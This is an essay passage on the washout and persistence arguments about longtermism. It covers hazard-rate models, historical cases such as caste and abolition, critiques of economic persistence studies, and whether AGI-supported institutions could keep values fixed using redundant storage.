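In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, published in *Utilitas*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel uses calculations like these to argue against longtermism on the scale of a billion years or more. One of his arguments concerns infinitely many consequences, and another concerns our ignorance of which actions help. He sets both problems aside in his negligibility argument, where he assumes that we can reasonably guess which actions improve the odds and considers how much difference they could make after the first billion years.

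Someone might give $100,000 in the hope that an extra trillion happy people will live more than a billion years from now. A long chain of events has to connect the gift to those lives. If any of those events doesn't happen, or would have happened without the gift, or if the final result would have been the same without it, the gift makes no difference.

Schwitzgebel supposes that the chain has a 50 per cent chance of breaking in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so the chance that the chain lasts that long is less than one in 10^1,000,000. With this constant hazard, the chain lasts about 144 years on average.

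He also compares the gift with a vote. In an election with ten million voters, one vote has very roughly a one in ten million chance of deciding the result. He thinks we should be many orders of magnitude less confident that a gift will lead to a trillion extra lives after a billion years. Before there can be a trillion descendants, hundreds of billions of other people must live, with plans of their own, and nearly all of them will be closer to the outcome than the donor is.

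One reply is that lock-in would stop all those people from undoing what the donor did. For the sake of argument, Schwitzgebel assumes a 1 per cent chance that, if humanity survives the next 10,000 years, it will nearly eliminate existential risk and lock in good values. He then assumes a 1 per cent chance of losing the benefit in each million years afterwards. A billion years contains a thousand such periods, so the chance that the benefit lasts that long is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 per cent. Multiplying this by the 1 per cent chance of lock-in gives about 4 chances in 10 million.

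The arithmetic is right, but on these figures only the future beyond a billion years is beyond our influence. A loss of 1 per cent per million years means an average duration of 100 million years. Multiplying that by the 1 per cent chance that lock-in happens at all gives an expected duration of a million years, so the far future still matters a great deal.

Schwitzgebel would probably object to this use of numbers that he calls generous. He thinks that at some point between a thousand and a billion years from now, unpredictable effects swamp any action available today. He also doubts that anyone could bind creative and intelligent generations to our values forever, and he thinks a very rigid world government might fail to cope with problems its founders hadn't foreseen. These are reasons to expect a higher hazard, but they depend on what people and machines are like, which nobody can settle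 by multiplying probabilities.

### When nobody knows the hazard

The figure of 0.99^1000 applies if the chance of loss is known to be 1 per cent per million years. Someone who accepts that lock-in might happen could well be unsure how secure it would be.

Suppose, then, that lock-in has a 1 per cent chance of happening, as before. If it does happen, there is a nine in ten chance that the hazard is the one Schwitzgebel gives and a one in ten chance that it is far lower, at one loss per ten billion years. With the lower hazard, the chance of lasting a billion years is exp(−0.1), or about 90 per cent. So the overall chance is

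0.01 × (0.9 × 0.00004 + 0.1 × 0.90) ≈ 0.0009.

That is about 9 in 10,000, some two thousand times the earlier figure, and almost all of it comes from the less probable hypothesis. Using the average of the two hazards in the formula would have put the chance of surviving a billion years, given lock-in, at about 1 in 9,000, when it should be about 1 in 11.

Tarsney points out that a constant but unknown hazard behaves like a falling one, because the longer something lasts, the more likely it is to be durable. In this example, the probability that the hazard is low starts at 10 per cent. It should rise to about 23 per cent if the locked-in values are still in place after 100 million years, and to more than 99.9 per cent if they are still in place after a billion. Schwitzgebel multiplies a thousand chances of 99 per cent, which is correct only for someone already certain of the hazard, because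 otherwise surviving one period gives information about the next.

However, the reply depends on giving the low hazard a probability of one in ten. If that probability is one in a million, the low hazard adds only about 2 per cent to Schwitzgebel's figure. It would need a probability of about one in 20,000 to contribute as much as the high hazard. We can use the formula to calculate a credence about survival from a credence about hazards, but not to determine the credence about hazards itself.

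Richard Chappell made a related reply in *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022) to an earlier version of the argument, which used a risk to humanity of perhaps 1 per cent a century over a million years. Chappell thought this too pessimistic, because people might spread to other stars, so that no single threat could reach them all, or an enormously powerful friendly AI might prevent anyone from doing grave harm. He argued that any non-trivial probability of such resilience is enough to keep the expected value of the far future astronomical. In the comments, Schwitzgebel conceded that a credence of around 1 per cent might be reasonable, but added that he was still wavering and might retract this.

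Chappell's reply depends heavily on what counts as a "non-trivial" credence. In the example above, one in ten is the probability of an order that would on average outlast the Sun, so it is more than a modest allowance for error. A sceptic can fairly ask why the probability should be one in ten rather than one in a million. Direct observation can't settle this, because an institution that has lasted two thousand years would almost certainly have done so under either hazard. Justifying a substantial credence in the lower hazard requires an account of what would remove the ordinary causes of change.

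### From the chance of lasting to the value of an action

The 9 in 10,000 is the chance that good values become locked in and survive for a billion years, not the chance that any particular person brings this about. To value an action, one has to replace the 1 per cent chance of lock-in with how much the action changes that chance.

Suppose a gift of $100,000 raises the chance of lock-in with good values by one in a billion, and that this outcome, if it survives, produces a trillion extra happy lives after the first billion years. The gift then adds about 90 lives in expectation under the mixed hazards, but only about 0.04 under Schwitzgebel's hazard alone. At the rate that Greaves and MacAskill give for bednets, the same money would save 25 lives. The choice between the two gifts therefore depends on how much credence one gives to the low hazard, and just as much on the one-in-a-billion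 figure, which is invented for this example. If the gift changes the chance of lock-in by only one in ten billion, bednets are the better gift under both assumptions.

Schwitzgebel argues that we shouldn't use effects after a billion years even to break a tie between two equal options. If the expected benefit of thinking about them is a quadrillionth of a life, it isn't worth a millisecond of effort. Such thinking also invites overconfidence and self-serving reasoning, so a decision that depends on it is more likely to be a mistake. This is a sensible warning about forecasts that people improvise for a particular decision. But it assumes that the expected benefit is tiny, so it gives little reason for doubt to someone with good grounds for thinking the benefit is large.

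### Tarsney's model: how long a difference has to last

Tarsney asks how low the hazard has to be for spending on the far future to do better than a good near-term use of money.

His model covers what he calls persistent-difference strategies, which try to steer the world into the better of two persistent states. The main example is the survival of civilisation. A nullifying event is anything that wipes out the difference the effort made. Civilisation might be saved and then perish in a later catastrophe. Or, if it had not been saved, a new intelligent species might have evolved on Earth, or settlers might have arrived from another part of the universe, so that there would have been a civilisation here in any case. The combined rate of all such events is the hazard, r. The value of the effort is

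p × ∫ v(t) × exp(−rt) dt,

where p is the change it makes to the chance of being in the better state, and v(t) is how much better that state is at time t. Tarsney starts the clock a thousand years from now and ignores any earlier benefits.

He compares two ways of spending $1 million. The first, public health in poor countries, buys about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years, each equivalent to one year in full health. The second is preventing extinction, for which he deliberately picks a very low value of p. He supposes that humanity could raise its chance of surviving a thousand years by 1 percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else throughout. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10^−14.

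In the steady-state version, people never leave the solar system, and civilisation produces 6 billion good years of life annually, about as many as now. Multiplying by p gives an expected benefit of 0.00012 life years for each year that the difference lasts. To match the health spending, the difference must last about 83 million years, which requires a hazard below about 0.000000012 a year. Tarsney considers this extremely demanding. The yearly chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth might alone exceed that limit.

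In the cubic-growth version, people start to settle other stars a thousand years from now and spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. The volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, and Tarsney assumes that each star supports 300 million people on average. The hazard now only has to be below about 0.000135 a year, which corresponds to an average duration of about 7,400 years. At that hazard, 99 per cent of the benefit arrives within about 74,000 years of the start.

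The thresholds differ by a factor of about ten thousand because growth makes durability far more valuable. In the steady state, cutting the hazard to a tenth makes the effort about ten times as valuable, until the end of the Earth's habitability limits the gain. With cubic growth, the same cut can make it ten thousand times as valuable, because the difference lasts ten times longer and reaches into periods when much more is at stake. Even so, at any constant hazard, exponential decay eventually outpaces cubic growth, and the expected benefit per year shrinks towards zero.

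How long an effect has to last depends on how much an action can do and how much is at stake each year, so neither threshold is a general standard of durability. If $1 million could cut the risk of extinction by one in ten billion, and the solar system came to hold a hundred times as much value as it does now, the steady-state threshold would rise to about 0.006 a year. A difference that lasted 170 years on average, counting from a thousand years in the future, would then be enough. Much of the difficulty in the steady-state version comes from Tarsney's cautious choice of p.

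Tarsney uses extinction as his example, but he suspects that reforms of institutions and social values have a higher hazard, because later people could reverse them fairly easily, or achieve them if they fail now. In the range where growth matters most, a hazard ten times as high makes an effort ten thousand times less valuable. Value lock-in would remove most of this disadvantage, since it would make values, good or bad, hard to change once the world had them.

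### Relying on tiny probabilities

Since nobody knows the true hazard, Tarsney also works out what happens if we spread our credence over several possibilities. He proposes minimum credences, below which he thinks a person would be overconfident, rather than a complete probability distribution. For example, he thinks we should give at least a one in a thousand chance to cubic growth and, if there is such growth, at least a one in a thousand chance to an annual hazard of one in a million or lower.

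Those two minimums are enough to reverse the result. Together they have a probability of only one in a million, but in that case the effort to prevent extinction does about 47 million times as much good as the health spending, so its expected value is at least 47 times as great even if almost everything else is unfavourable. Adding a one in a million chance that people will build vast computers around stars to run happy minds raises the figure into the billions. One of the paper's reviewers suggested that such a scenario might deserve a probability nearer 10^−1000, which Tarsney thought overconfident. We can't settle this disagreement mathematically, just as we can't settle the one over Schwitzgebel's hazard.

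Tarsney is uneasy that the case for the far future depends on tiny probabilities. The $1 million has 2 chances in 10^14 of making any difference, and most of the value lies in improbable scenarios. If those scenarios have a one in a million chance, the combined chance is 2 in 10^20. He suggests a rough test of how far a choice depends on such chances: ignore the most extreme good and bad outcomes, and see how much probability must be left out before the choice changes. On pessimistic assumptions, leaving out chances of around one in 10^18 might be enough to change it. On more optimistic assumptions, where the money changes the odds by one in ten million and settlement of the stars is likely, it might be necessary to ignore chances as large as one in a hundred million.

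Someone might refuse to act on such small chances. In *How to neglect the long term*, Hayden Wilkinson argues that people who would reject longtermism on moral grounds alone, even if we had promising means of benefiting vast numbers of future people, must give up other principles that are hard to abandon. He thinks critics would do better to dispute the facts. This doesn't quite settle Tarsney's worry, because 2 chances in 10^20 is hardly promising. But it does suggest that the debate should be about the size of the hazard and how much anyone can do to change the outcome.

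### Ord's four kinds of change

Tarsney models a world that is in one of two states. Ord represents history as a curve of value over time, which can take any shape, and calculates how much four simple changes to the curve would add to the area under it.

An advancement moves the whole future curve earlier by a fixed amount of time. A speed-up compresses the curve, so that what would have taken 101 years takes 100, and what would have taken 1,010 years takes 1,000. A gain raises the curve by the same amount at every moment, and an enhancement raises it by the same percentage.

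Suppose the world now produces 1 unit of value a year, climbs steadily to 10 units a year over 10,000 years, and then stays there until something external, like a dying star, ends it. The table shows how much value each change adds if the future lasts a million years and if it lasts a billion.

| Change | What it adds | Future of a million years | Future of a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement of one year | (final value − present value) × years advanced | 9 | 9 |
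| Speed-up of 1 per cent | (final value − average value) × fraction of time saved × length | about 450 | about 450 |
| Gain of 0.01 units a year | size of gain × length | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Enhancement of 1 per cent | percentage × average value × length | about 100,000 | about 100 million |

The advancement in effect exchanges a year at the present level of value for a year at the final level, so its benefit does not depend on the length of the future. The formula for a speed-up includes that length, but in this case the gap between the final and average values shrinks as the future gets longer, and the two effects cancel out. The only benefit of the speed-up is that the world reaches its peak about a century sooner. A speed-up is worth more in a longer future only if value keeps rising.

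The result also depends on what ends civilisation. If a dangerous invention destroys it, earlier progress may also bring that invention forward. The advancement then loses a year at the present level, and the 1 per cent speed-up loses about 1 per cent of the entire future. Ord notes that progress could still be good in that case if it advanced safety faster than danger, or if it skipped over some of the risk.

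The value of gains and enhancements grows in proportion to the length of the future only because Ord defines them as permanent. He models temporary changes by multiplying the effect by a curve that fades with time, such as the survival curve from the hazard model. With a hazard of one in a thousand a year, the gain of 0.01 units a year is worth only about 10 units in expectation, whether the future lasts a million years or a billion. Its value keeps growing with the length of the future only if the hazard is close to zero.

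Ord thinks many supposed gains and enhancements would fail the test of contingency. Those that pass mostly involve some kind of permanence, such as saving an irreplaceable thing from destruction or improving humanity's values before they become locked in. Preventing extinction has the same mathematical form as an enhancement. Raising the chance of survival from 80 to 81 per cent multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, an increase of 1.25 per cent.

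### Mattering without lock-in

An advancement doesn't require lock-in of anyone's values or institutions, but in the example all 9 units arrive during the 10,000-year climb, so it adds nothing to the future after that. The one-year lead also has to last that long. If a rival would have made the same breakthrough six months later, half the lead disappears at once. Ord suggests that gaining a one-year lead in everything might take something like a year's work by everybody alive. He estimates that, for a future of a million years, such a lead would be about as valuable as improving the chance of survival by one in a million, which seems much easier to achieve.

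Tarsney's cubic-growth version is a better candidate, at least for the nearer part of the far future. If civilisation is spreading through space, a difference that lasts several thousand years can be worth a great deal tens of thousands of years from now. This is much shorter than lock-in, which lasts for millions of years. But the difference would still have to last longer than most governments do, and people would have to have settled other star systems.

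In one case, which Tarsney mentions in a footnote, an effect never fades even though nothing stays fixed. Suppose a society's moral outlook moves up or down one step each generation, with equal chances of each. A reformer who moves it up one step raises its expected position by one step in every later generation. The society won't stay at any particular level, and the range of positions it might reach keeps widening, which is the opposite of lock-in.

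This works only if the scale has no ends and nothing pulls the society back towards a middle position. If some constant feature of human nature removed 1 per cent of any departure from the middle in each generation, half of the reformer's step would be gone after 69 generations. The effect also fades if the scale has ends and a society that reaches either one can wander back. With a hundred steps between the worst outlook and the best, where the society started hardly matters after several thousand generations. But if a society that reaches either end is locked in there, the reformer's step has a permanent effect. One step up at the beginning raises the society's chance of finishing at the top by exactly one percentage point, however long it wanders first.

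## The historical record of lasting and vanished changes

The models require a hazard rate, which we can't derive from mathematics alone. We might be able to estimate one from history, since people have been founding religions, passing laws and changing their moral views for thousands of years. But the changes must be contingent as well as lasting, meaning that things could have gone otherwise, and nobody can observe the history in which they did. Historians have to guess at it, usually by looking at similar societies.

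### Caste in India

Caste is probably the best-documented case of a social rule lasting for thousands of years. Most Indians belong to a *jati*, a group whose members traditionally marry one another and once shared an occupation. These marriage patterns leave traces in people's genes. In *Who We Are and How We Got Here* (2018), the geneticist David Reich reports that *jati* groups in the same village typically differ genetically two to three times as much as northern Europeans differ from southern Europeans. About a third of the groups he analysed were at least as closed to outsiders as Ashkenazi Jews.

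The Vysya of southern India, about five million people, descend from a small population that lived between two and three thousand years ago. Reich's team could still detect that small founding population, which means almost nobody has married into the group since. If 1 per cent of each generation's parents had been outsiders, only 37 per cent of the group's ancestry would go back to the founders after a hundred generations.

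Genes show who married whom, but we depend on texts for evidence of contempt, which is the main reason for thinking caste a great evil. A hymn in the Rig Veda, composed in the second millennium BC, describes priests as coming from the mouth of a sacrificed god and labourers from his feet, and later law codes prescribe how to keep the ranks apart. These texts are suggestive, though a law code is poor evidence of how villagers behaved.

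India's caste system may not have been inevitable. Reich and his colleagues found that populations across India mixed widely until about 1,900 years ago, so strict separation was not a permanent feature of Indian society. Related peoples who settled in Persia, Greece and Rome had at most weaker hereditary classes. Military and economic competition don't seem to require caste either, since assigning work by birth wastes talent. Still, something in the politics of ancient India may have made caste almost certain there, and we can't rule that out from a single case.

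### Vegetarianism, alcohol and the arena

Indian vegetarianism is about as old. Concern for animals seems to have started with the early Jains and spread to Buddhists and Hindus, and in the third century BC the emperor Ashoka issued edicts restricting slaughter. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2021, 39 per cent of Indian adults called themselves vegetarian. Many religions have fasts from meat, but very few large civilisations have come to value animals for their own sake, which makes the Indian case look contingent. The anthropologist Marvin Harris argued that protecting cattle made economic sense for farmers who needed oxen, which might explain a taboo on beef but not a refusal to eat chicken. The practice has lasted better than the original reason for it, as many Hindus today avoid meat partly for reasons of ritual purity and caste.

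Orthodox Islam has forbidden alcohol for fourteen centuries, and a map of how much people drink still roughly shows where Muslims live. Climate may explain some of this, because people generally drink less near the equator, but the differences are too sharp for climate to explain them fully. The rule could easily have been different, since Christianity arose in the same region and put wine at the centre of its main rite. How far the rule spread also depended on battles, such as the Muslim defeat at Tours in 732 and the victory over a Chinese army at Talas in 751.

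The United States adopted a similar ban on alcohol in 1920 and repealed it in 1933. Scripture, religious courts and upbringing supported the Islamic ban, while the American one relied on a constitutional amendment and the police. It is harder to say whether the Islamic ban passes Beckstead's third test, moral significance, since alcohol causes a lot of pleasure and a lot of harm.

The Romans watched gladiators fight for more than six centuries, until the games died out in the fifth century AD. In *The Rise of Christianity* (1996), the sociologist Rodney Stark credits Christians, who condemned the games and banned them once they had the power. Stark is not neutral, and Christian Europe later broke criminals on the wheel in public. The pagan Romans had also suppressed human sacrifice among the Carthaginians and the Celts, so ending a cruel custom didn't require Christianity. The games might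 well have ended anyway. If so, Christians may have brought the end forward by only a few generations, even though the games have been gone for fifteen centuries.

Old customs can also disappear quickly. In *Mabiki*, the historian Fabian Drixler estimates that perhaps one life in three in eighteenth-century eastern Japan ended in infanticide, which many villages regarded as acceptable. Governments then made women report their pregnancies and paid poor families to raise their children. By 1850 a typical couple in the region was bringing up four or five. (One reviewer thought that abortion explained more of the missing births than infanticide did.)

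### Whether abolition was inevitable

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill uses the abolition of slavery as his main test of how contingent moral change is. Slavery was common in agricultural societies for thousands of years, and today no country permits it by law. If abolition was inevitable, the abolitionists only made it happen sooner.

MacAskill, drawing on historians such as Christopher Leslie Brown, doubts that economic change made the abolition of slavery inevitable. The usual argument is that industrial economies run on wage labour, so slavery would have died out once it stopped being profitable. But plantations in the British Caribbean were still profitable when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. When Parliament abolished slavery itself in 1833, it agreed to pay the owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending. The Dutch also had a rich commercial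 economy, but no comparable popular movement against slavery. Brown thinks the British campaign grew out of particular circumstances, including the work of the Quakers and the shock of losing the American colonies, and might easily never have happened.

However, the Haitian Revolution, which began in 1791, suggests that slavery faced threats that didn't depend on British opinion. MacAskill's evidence makes it plausible that without the abolitionist campaign slavery would have lasted decades longer, perhaps a century or more. It is much weaker evidence about whether slavery would still be legal in the year 3000, which is what matters for the far future. Abolition wasn't completely secure either, since Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union each put millions of people to forced labour in the twentieth century.

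### The lifespan of constitutions

Caste and the ban on alcohol are famous partly because they lasted. Counting every example of a type of institution, including the failures, gives a less selective figure. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton did this in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) and estimated the life expectancy of a national constitution at about 19 years.

If every constitution had the same constant hazard of 1 in 19 a year, the chance of one lasting 230 years would be about 1 in 180,000. Countries have adopted only several hundred since 1789, yet the American one is still in force. Either some constitutions are much more durable than others, or they become harder to replace as they age, so the average lifespan is a poor guide to how long the most durable ones last.

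It also measures how long documents last, and their contents can outlast them. France has replaced its constitution many times since the Revolution, but the current one still affirms the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man.

### Persistence studies

Since about 2000, economists have tried to measure long-run effects statistically. Cioni, Federico and Vasta (2022), in *Persistence studies*, counted 75 articles of this kind in ten leading economics journals since 2001. The usual design takes a set of places or peoples, some of which had a stronger dose of a past event than others, and fits an equation of the form

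present outcome = a + b × past event + c × controls + error.

The controls are other things that might explain the outcome, such as climate, wealth or colonial rule. If b is still clearly different from zero after the economists allow for these, they conclude that the event had a lasting effect. They test this difference with the t-statistic, which is b divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. By convention, a t-statistic above about 2 or below about -2 counts as significant.

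A correlation like this can fall short in several ways. *Persistence a critical review* (2023), a supplement to *What We Owe the Future*, separately examines whether historical differences persist, whether such data can show cause and effect, and whether culture is what carries the differences forward.

Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon (2011) asked whether the slave trade had made Africans less trusting. Raiders captured people for the trade, but neighbours, relatives and chiefs also sold them. Nunn and Wantchekon estimated how many people from each ethnic group were shipped as slaves between 1400 and 1900, and compared this with 2005 survey answers from about 20,000 people in 17 countries. People from ethnic groups that had lost more members to the trade trusted others less. For each standard deviation increase in exposure to the trade, trust was 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations lower,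 depending on whom people were asked about.

The effect is small, with exposure to the slave trade accounting for about 1 per cent of the variation between people in trust in neighbours. It also may not be permanent. Nunn and Wantchekon point out that East Germans' views on the role of government, formed over 45 years of division, were converging on West German views at a rate that would close the gap in another 20 to 40 years. The slave trade lasted more than four centuries and had ended only about a century before the survey, so they may have measured its effect while it was fading. *Heterogeneous Effects of the Slave Trade on Mistrust in Africa* (Berggreen and Gokmen, 2024) re-examined the study and found that the slave trade led to mistrust only in societies that had practised slavery.

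When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348, people in many towns accused Jewish residents of poisoning the wells and murdered them. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), the economists Voigtländer and Voth compared these towns with towns that had no such pogroms, using records from nearly six hundred years later. Attacks on Jews in the 1920s were six times more likely in the towns with medieval pogroms. The Nazi share of the vote in 1928 was 1.5 times as high there, though the party won only 2.6 per cent nationally, so the gap was probably about a percentage point.

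The ratio for attacks is based on few events. Voigtländer and Voth recorded 20 pogroms in the 1920s, 19 of them in places with medieval violence. One more attack in a town without that history would have roughly halved the ratio.

The link was weaker in the cities of the Hanseatic League, a medieval trading alliance, and in cities that grew fast after 1750. Most of the towns in the study were small, and few outsiders moved in. One of them, Deggendorf in Bavaria, celebrated its massacre of 1337 every year until 1968. So the hatred seems to have lasted best where the same families stayed and kept teaching it.

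### Kelly's criticism and the replies

The economist Morgan Kelly argued in *Understanding Persistence* (2020) that many of these findings might come from the geography of the data. Many things in Italy, for instance, vary from north to south, so two of them may well be correlated even if they have nothing to do with each other. Neighbouring places also resemble each other, so a sample of 250 towns may contain far less information than 250 independent observations would. A standard error that ignores this will be too small, and the t-statistic too large. When Kelly applied basic checks for spatial trends to 25 well-known studies, the effects typically shrank by more than half.

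In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) show how often spatial noise can look like historical persistence. They scattered 250 imaginary towns at random over a square and gave each a "historical" score and a "modern" score from two unrelated patterns of spatial noise. When the standard error ignored the spatial pattern, the t-statistic was beyond 2 in 38 per cent of runs, instead of the expected 5 per cent or so. In 8 per cent of runs it was beyond 4, which would look like overwhelming evidence in a real study.

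They then re-tested one leading result from each of 30 published studies. They added flexible controls for location and divided each sample into a few large blocks, usually four, because large blocks are closer to being independent of each other than neighbouring towns are. Only two results were still significant at the 5 per cent level, one about the Spanish Inquisition and one about folklore, and two more were significant at the 10 per cent level. Thirty tests of effects that didn't exist would on average produce 1.5 significant results at the 5 per cent level and three at the 10 per cent level, so finding two and four is hardly better than chance. The p-value, the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if there were no effect, was 0.58 for the slave trade and mistrust and 0.07 for the medieval pogroms.

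However, a result that isn't significant doesn't show that there was no effect, as Conley and Kelly stress. With four blocks, their test requires a t-statistic of 3.2 for significance, so it would often miss a real but modest effect. The p-values as a whole also look less like chance than the number of significant results does. If none of the 30 effects were real, about 15 of the p-values should be above 0.5, but only five are. Some of the effects may therefore be real, but journals published these papers because the correlations looked strong, which would push the p-values down even if none were.

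In *Persistence*, a survey of the field, Voth (2020) accepts that p-hacking (trying many analyses until one comes out significant) and wrongly attributed causes are common problems, but questions the recent critiques and concludes that persistence is real. Joseph Francis later challenged Voth's own study on different grounds. He used language models to recode its historical sources, and argued that the findings were fragile and depended on doubtful coding choices. In *Persistence Perpetuated, Response to Joseph Francis* (2026), Voigtländer and Voth report that most of the individual results remain significant even with Francis's data, which answers the objection about coding but not the one about geography.

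Some of the disagreement is about what to study next. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, in *Historical Persistence*, consider the main open question to be when persistence does and doesn't happen. The German trading cities offer a plausible clue, but a pattern within one contested correlation is weak evidence.

### Thorstad's argument from rapid diminution

In *The scope of longtermism*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses this research to argue that long-run effects rarely determine which option is best. His argument depends on how fast the probability of an effect falls as its size grows. If an effect ten times as large is always a hundred times less likely, the largest effects add almost nothing to an action's expected value, but if it is only five times less likely, they dominate. Thorstad thinks the probability falls quickly for most actions, which he calls rapid diminution. He illustrates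 this with a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten lives saved, on which the chance of saving more than fifty is below one in a million.

If he is right, economists should have trouble finding events with large and lasting effects, and he thinks they do. His most striking evidence is the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam. Half a century later, researchers found no significant differences between the most and least heavily bombed areas in population, poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s.

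Thorstad gives three reasons for caution about the positive findings. The findings are few, critics dispute many of them, and most of the events behind them mattered at least as much at the time as they did later. The slave trade, for example, killed and enslaved millions of people, and those harms would remain a major part of its impact even if it had also reduced trust for centuries.

The bombing studies show less than they appear to because they compare districts within a country, so they can't detect effects shared by every district. For example, all of Japan, bombed or not, has been governed since 1947 under a constitution drafted during the American occupation. Thorstad himself notes that the atomic bombs had significant effects, since they ended a major war. We should also expect a district's population to recover after a war, because advantages such as a good harbour remain. There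 may be nothing similar to restore moral beliefs after they change.

Thorstad's argument is convincing about ordinary actions. Beckstead had suggested that the main value of curing a child's blindness might lie in its long-run effects, and Thorstad replies that for most children it lies in being able to see. But an action someone chooses because it could have permanent effects isn't ordinary. Thorstad agrees that a single such option can be enough to make the far future decisive, and thinks the search for dangerous asteroids may have been one, since survival can last a very long time. In a comment on Riley Harris's *Summary* (2023) of the paper, Artūrs Kaņepājs made a similar point about absorbing states, which nothing ever leaves. History does contain permanent changes, such as the extinction of the dodo in the seventeenth century.

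The scarcity of evidence doesn't show that effects fade quickly, either. If one action in ten thousand had an enormous and permanent effect, a sample of 75 articles could easily miss it, even though that action might account for most of the expected value of all ten thousand.

Thorstad doubts that most work against extinction escapes his argument. If the risks are high, another catastrophe will probably follow any we prevent, and if they are low, it is hard to find one to prevent. The first problem is weaker if the risk later falls, as in Sittler's example. Thorstad adds that big industries are hard to steer. Effective altruists put at least $30 million into OpenAI, hoping to make the AI industry more careful, and lost their seats on its board after a dispute in late 2023.

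He places the burden of proof on anyone who claims that an action will have large lasting effects. This seems fair for value lock-in, because the historical record includes many permanent extinctions but no set of values that we know to be permanent.

### From thousands of years to millions

Even caste, taken at face value, is far less durable than lock-in requires. A rule with a hazard of 1 in 1,000 a year has only a 5 per cent chance of lasting 3,000 years, so surviving that long would be fairly good evidence that its hazard is lower. Lasting a million years would require a hazard about a thousand times lower still.

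Caste is an example because it survived. If a thousand societies had adopted rules with that same hazard of 1 in 1,000 a year, about fifty of the rules would still be in force after 3,000 years, and people would now be writing about their durability. Most of the other 950 would have left little trace. An opposite bias hides some lasting effects. When an effect has spread to everyone, no unaffected society remains for comparison, and people may take the result for human nature. Data sets also omit any religion that would have shaped the whole world if it had not lost an early war.

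Past hazard rates also reflect particular causes of change: conquest, migration, epidemics, trade, the deaths of rulers, and children who disagreed with their parents. Some writers expect technology to remove most of these causes. If it does, the historical rates would be much too high for the future. The rates could also be too low. Voigtländer and Voth remark at the start of their study of six centuries of hatred that attitudes to homosexuality, working women and premarital sex have changed radically since the 1960s.

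## Engineering analysis: whether goals can be kept fixed

Values change even in societies that nobody invades. People die, and their children believe slightly different things. Later officials interpret the founders' written instructions in ways the founders would have rejected. In their Forethought report, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove these internal causes of change, so that an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years. Whether it could also hold off rivals is more a question of strategy than of engineering.

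Nobody knows how much past change came from people dying. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession problems were by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons first. People also change their minds during their lives, because they get older or hungrier, because others pressure them, or because they hear a good argument.

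People also cannot determine what their successors will want. Parents and schools influence children but do not control them, and a ruler has to govern through officials who have their own aims, such as survival and status.

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that religions and political institutions can survive for centuries partly because people can copy scriptures and constitutions unchanged. But a text records only a small part of what its writers thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined, so readers have to decide how the text applies, and its meaning can shift even if the words stay the same.

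Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that fixing an institution's goals would be feasible, and say little about whether anyone would do it. They assume AGI that costs no more than human workers, but not superintelligence. They don't expect stable institutions to be possible as soon as AGI exists, because somebody with large resources would first have to want one and develop the technology.

### Storing values without loss

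Whole-brain emulation would simulate a particular person's brain on a computer in enough detail to think as that person does. If it became possible, an institution could store its founders' minds and ask them about any new case. Without it, the founders could train an AI system to understand their views, let it question them at length about borderline cases, and store that system instead. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect newly designed AGI to arrive before emulation, so most of their argument is about the AI system.

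Either kind of mind would be a long string of bits, and stray radiation can flip a bit. A reader asked Finnveden how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (8 × 10^15 bits) intact for a billion years. In his example, he assumed an error rate of about 1.5 × 10^−11 per bit per day, a figure for ordinary computer memory. The computer stores several copies of each bit and once a day resets them all to the majority value, so an error becomes permanent only if most of the copies flip on the same day. If p is the daily chance that one copy flips, the daily chance of a permanent error in a given bit is about 3p² with three copies and 10p³ with five.

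| Copies of each bit | Daily chance of a permanent error in one bit | Result for a petabyte after a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 × 10^−11 | more than 99 per cent of bits have flipped at least once |
| 3 | 7 × 10^−22 | about 2 million errors |
| 5 | 3 × 10^−32 | 99.99 per cent chance of no errors at all |

Going from three copies to five takes only two more petabytes, but it makes an error about 20 billion times less likely. Frequent checking also matters, because about 13 errors would get through if the computer reset the five copies once a year instead of once a day.

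Majority votes don't help if an earthquake destroys the whole machine, so Finnveden adds more sites. Suppose there are five sites, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster on any day, and engineers replace a lost site within a day. The chance that at least one site is always working is then 99.96 per cent over a billion years. Five copies at each site take up 25 petabytes. Keeping 25 copies of all of a civilisation's data would be a heavy burden, but doing so for the minds of a few decision-makers would take few resources.

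All these figures assume that failures are independent. If there were also a one in ten million chance each year of an event that destroyed all five sites at once, it would probably not happen in a million years, but it would happen about a hundred times in a billion years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could still destroy the stored values.

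Archivists are less confident about storage. *More on Digital Archival Storage* (2008), from Digital Scholarship, excerpts an article in which the engineer David Rosenthal asks what it would take to have an even chance of keeping a petabyte undamaged for a century. Without repairs, half of any set of bits would have to last 8 × 10^17 years, about 60 million times the age of the universe. Rosenthal concluded that the problem is in one sense unsolvable, because nobody could afford an experiment big enough to confirm that a system was that reliable, and the results would come too late to be useful.

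That is a good reason not to trust a figure like 99.99 per cent. It is a weaker objection to the scheme itself, because engineers who check the copies every day would find out if errors were more common than expected, and could add more copies. But they might not notice a fault in the checking software, which could damage every copy in the same way.

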